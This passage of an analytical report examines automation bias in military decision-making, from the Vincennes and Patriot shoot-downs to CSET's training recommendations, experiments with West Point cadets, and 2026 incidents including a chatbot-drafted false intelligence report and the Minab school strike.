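According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. If so, the crew made the opposite mistake from the one in the Patriot case by not believing a system that was right.

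The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirms that AEGIS's altitude data were accurate and that the aircraft was not descending, but it does not support the claim that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues' source for that claim is a 2018 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. In an endorsement included in the investigation report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that AEGIS "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People still had to make that identification. He added that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter. The chairman was defending the captain and had a motive to play down what the crew could have known, but AEGIS could not recognise an airliner, so it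 cannot have identified the aircraft as one.

The crew's mistake seems to have begun when they believed a machine reading. An operator queried the aircraft by IFF and received a code that Iranian F-14s were using, but the airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the aircraft as it flew away, so the reply may have come from another plane. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

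The altitude error came later, when the aircraft was between 12 and 15 miles away. A sailor reported that it was losing height, and three others agreed. But it was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, higher than the sailor's earlier estimate of 11,000. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The chairman doubted that either error changed the outcome, since the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching his ship during a battle.

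The IFF code could therefore be cited as evidence of over-trust, and the altitude as evidence of bias against the automation. The case for over-trust is stronger, because the crew accepted the code and based further judgments on it, whereas the chairman's account contains no sign that anyone rejected the correct altitude rather than misreading it. The chairman wanted the Navy to consider showing on the ship's large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending, which suggests that he saw a design problem. Kahn and colleagues mention in an endnote that later Navy research also pointed to the interface, and to confirmation bias. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, covers Flight 655 and the Patriot shoot-downs in the same chapter, on the human operator's role in targeting decisions, which fits the record better than contrasting them as cases of too little and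 too much trust.

### What the comparison can show

Even with the facts corrected, these cases cannot show which service has the safer approach. Kahn and colleagues chose them because something had gone wrong, and give no figures for how often crews under each approach identified aircraft correctly. The conditions were also very different. The Patriot crews were guarding troops against ballistic missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying overhead. The Vincennes crew was fighting a surface battle close to a civilian air route, in one of the first combat uses of AEGIS.

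Revised rules of engagement may have mattered more on the Vincennes than the Navy's attitude to automation. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before, and Navy commanders then received rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. The change made it easier to fire at an unidentified aircraft, however little or much the crew trusted AEGIS. Kahn and colleagues mention the Stark only as a source of stress.

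A fairer test would give crews trained under each approach the same simulated attack, with a mix of friendly, civilian and hostile tracks. It would have to count both the missiles they let through and the friendly aircraft they shot down, because a service could easily reduce either number by accepting more of the other.

A more recent accident suggests that some of the Navy's problems have little to do with the choice between human and machine. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. The Navy's investigators blamed a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Forceful backup means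 that sailors speak up when they think a colleague is making a mistake. Having several people in the loop helps only if they are willing to do this. On the Vincennes, one officer raised the possibility that the aircraft was an airliner, but the rest of the team carried on.

Kahn and colleagues point out that both services have used their systems successfully for decades. They conclude that neither approach is fail-safe, and do not claim that either is safer. A service has to choose a policy that suits what the technology can do, what its users understand and where they will use it, and review that policy as the technology changes.

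The Defense Science Board found that operating the Patriot largely automatically would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control. But commanders were also trying to give people more control when they put the launchers on standby in 2003, and the F/A-18 was lost because they had left the batteries in automatic mode.

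## What CSET recommends on training and design, and whether it works

CSET's advice on preventing such accidents has become more specific over time. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues mainly asked for research. They wanted the Pentagon to test human-machine teams under operational conditions, because stress changes how people treat a machine. They also wanted it to work on the problem with allies, whose soldiers may trust AI more or less than Americans do.

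*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) makes a recommendation for each level of its framework. Users should meet a qualification standard, which Tesla never required of Autopilot drivers. Designs should be consistent, which Boeing's design of the 737 Max was not. Organisations should review their policies regularly so that a rule made for one threat, like the Army's default to automatic mode, doesn't stay in force after that threat has passed.

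In April 2025 CSET published more detailed advice for commanders who use AI decision support systems, which analyse information or propose actions:

- Commanders should decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use the software, and prepare them to change its settings as the risks change.
- Operators should learn what the software can and can't do, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for an official qualification.
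- Units should go through regular certification and share performance data with the specialists who test the software.
- Units should have a responsible AI officer, on the model of existing military safety programmes, to spread new information and report accidents.
- That officer should keep a record of the software's flaws and its users' mistakes.

An examination can show that an operator knows a system's limits, but she may not act on that knowledge. The students in Skitka's research often didn't. Certification could be a better check if examiners slipped wrong recommendations into an exercise and counted how many the unit accepted. They would also have to count the correct recommendations the unit rejected, or it could pass by rejecting every recommendation.

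Calibrating trust also depends on knowing how often the software is right. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack good models and direct data. An air defence crew can learn how accurately software predicts a missile's path, but data about war are too scarce to give a commander a comparable measure for predictions of an enemy general's next move. CSET advises users to accept that certainty is impossible in such cases. That is sensible, but users still don't know how much weight to give the software's answer.

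### What the Pentagon has adopted

The Pentagon accepts the general idea. Its responsible AI principles require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require personnel to use appropriate judgement. The United States has also endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had joined by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Both documents are older than CSET's 2024 and 2025 recommendations, so they aren't evidence that the Pentagon followed CSET's advice.

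CNN reported in September 2026 that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Some units may run their own examinations or certification, but these would fall far short of the common routine that CSET proposed.

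The Pentagon is adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of an attack, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

### Can training calibrate trust?

Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that training can reduce complacency and other evidence that it can increase over-reliance. The content of the training may explain some of the difference. A crew that has practised only with software that works will learn to accept its answers. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Trainers could therefore deliberately show soldiers the machine's failures,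 although soldiers who see too many might learn to ignore a good system.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, who later co-wrote CSET's 2024 report, studied whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

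Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and they could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

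People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the strongest backgrounds in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

A short training course, such as a two-hour introduction, might therefore take a soldier from too much suspicion to too much confidence. But the experiment compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course. People who know a lot about AI may also be more careful in general. And the sample included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

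### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz ran the same task at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. In their 2026 paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, they compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey. To make the groups similar, they kept only members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

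| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The adjusted estimate accounts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. It is higher than the figure above it mainly because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow.

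The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to abandon a correct answer on the AI's advice. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. They changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, so they were not especially suspicious of machines. From this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

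That conclusion holds for over-trust at most. The researchers had predicted that the cadets would also reject correct advice less often, but found no significant difference. The rejection figures may not measure algorithm aversion. The paper says they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts are too high for that. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 519 of them (44 per cent). The published results cover 516 rounds, which must be nearly all the rounds with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed.

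About half of that advice was correct, and the results record cadets as rejecting the correct advice 229 times, almost nine times in ten. But the cadets got 77 per cent right in practice, so they can't have needed correcting that often. In many of the 229 cases, the cadet probably already had the right answer, saw the AI give the same one and kept it.

Another problem is that the advice was right about half the time, even when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. In a choice between friend and enemy, that is no better than chance, so a person who ignored all the advice would have lost nothing on average. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets would rely enough on software that was right 95 per cent of the time.

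The study also cannot show that West Point's training caused the cadets' advantage. Cadets differ from the public because they chose to apply, the academy selected them and they did better at the task. Members of the public got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. That weakens the idea that AI education explains the result, although the analysis looked for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curved one.

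The public sample also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and three years before the cadets did. The researchers reply, correctly, that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but attitudes to an AI adviser could still have changed in those three years.

The participants were also cadets, not yet officers, and they took an online survey of about 12 minutes for a little course credit, without the fear and fatigue of combat. The survey tested only errors of commission. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the pilots in the cockpit experiments saw the machine's answer first. Committing to an answer may make people more willing to defend it. If so, software that requires operators to enter their judgement before it shows its output could reduce automation bias, though decisions would take somewhat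 longer.

Kahn worked on both the experiment and the 2024 report, so the experiment is not an independent test of CSET's advice, though that is no reason to dismiss the result. The paper even repeats the report's mistaken claim that AEGIS had identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. A stronger study would randomly assign soldiers to different kinds of training and test them before and after with an aid of known accuracy.

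### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Schuler's account of CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

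CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like textbook automation bias, but notes that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the error. The label fits if the analyst ignored evidence against the chatbot's answer, or could easily have checked it and didn't. The case would be different if the analyst's superiors had told staff to rely on the chatbot.

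The people who received the report made a different mistake. Because the report had the familiar format of an intelligence product, they may not have known that a chatbot had written it, and may have been trusting a colleague rather than a machine. Training the analyst would not protect them. The report would need to show which claims came from AI and what evidence supported those claims. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

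The case also counts in favour of human review. Someone did go back to the evidence in time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing mostly children. A Pentagon report attributed the strike to a "targeting error", according to Turse (2026) in *Pentagon Report*. Turse puts the number of dead at 175 or more, while other counts are slightly above 150.

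The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is outdated data. The site had once been military, but the intelligence record had not been updated, as Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that an analyst had noticed the change years earlier and noted it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. The Russian state outlet Vesti relayed Bloomberg's report in Shafirko (2026), *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*.

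The role of AI is less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review also told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts contributed to the strike, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the review's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published the review by late October.

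David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't rule out automation bias. Investigators would need to establish what information that person could see. Someone who checked Maven's recommendation against the official database would have found the same outdated entry, and so would someone choosing targets without any AI. The case for automation bias is stronger if recent images were available and nobody checked them because Maven had already recommended the target.

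Commanders may also have left no time to check the targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel and could have prepared some targets well in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions rather than with a biased operator.

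The same question arises over Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza. Keating cites *+972 Magazine*'s reporting that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for it, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who approves a target may fully understand the error rate.

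CSET's proposals would help with some of this. Criteria for use could have slowed the strikes or required a fresh image of each target, and an incident record would let other units learn from the school strike without waiting for leaks. Operator examinations would have done little about a database that wasn't linked to the relevant note. After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That should help if the software can find newer information.

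### Too much reliance or too little adoption

Emelia Probasco, another co-author of the 2024 report, warned in August 2026 that AI could erode military judgement, much as autopilots may erode pilots' flying skills. The cadet experiment can't detect such a loss, because the cadets had just learned to identify the aircraft themselves. Regular practice without the software would be one precaution, and would also let commanders measure how much skill their staff had kept.

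Other analysts see slow adoption, or reflexive doubt about AI, as the larger problem, and they have a case. Before the war, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that refused such a tool would need more staff and time, and might lose lives if an enemy acted faster. People without AI also work from old databases and misread ships' manifests, so the errors of 2026 don't by themselves show that the military would have done better without it.

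But savings in time and staff don't measure accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI doesn't show that AI caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for them can change too. To settle the question, researchers would need error rates for comparable targets chosen with and without the software. The performance data and incident records that CSET wants units to keep could supply those rates.
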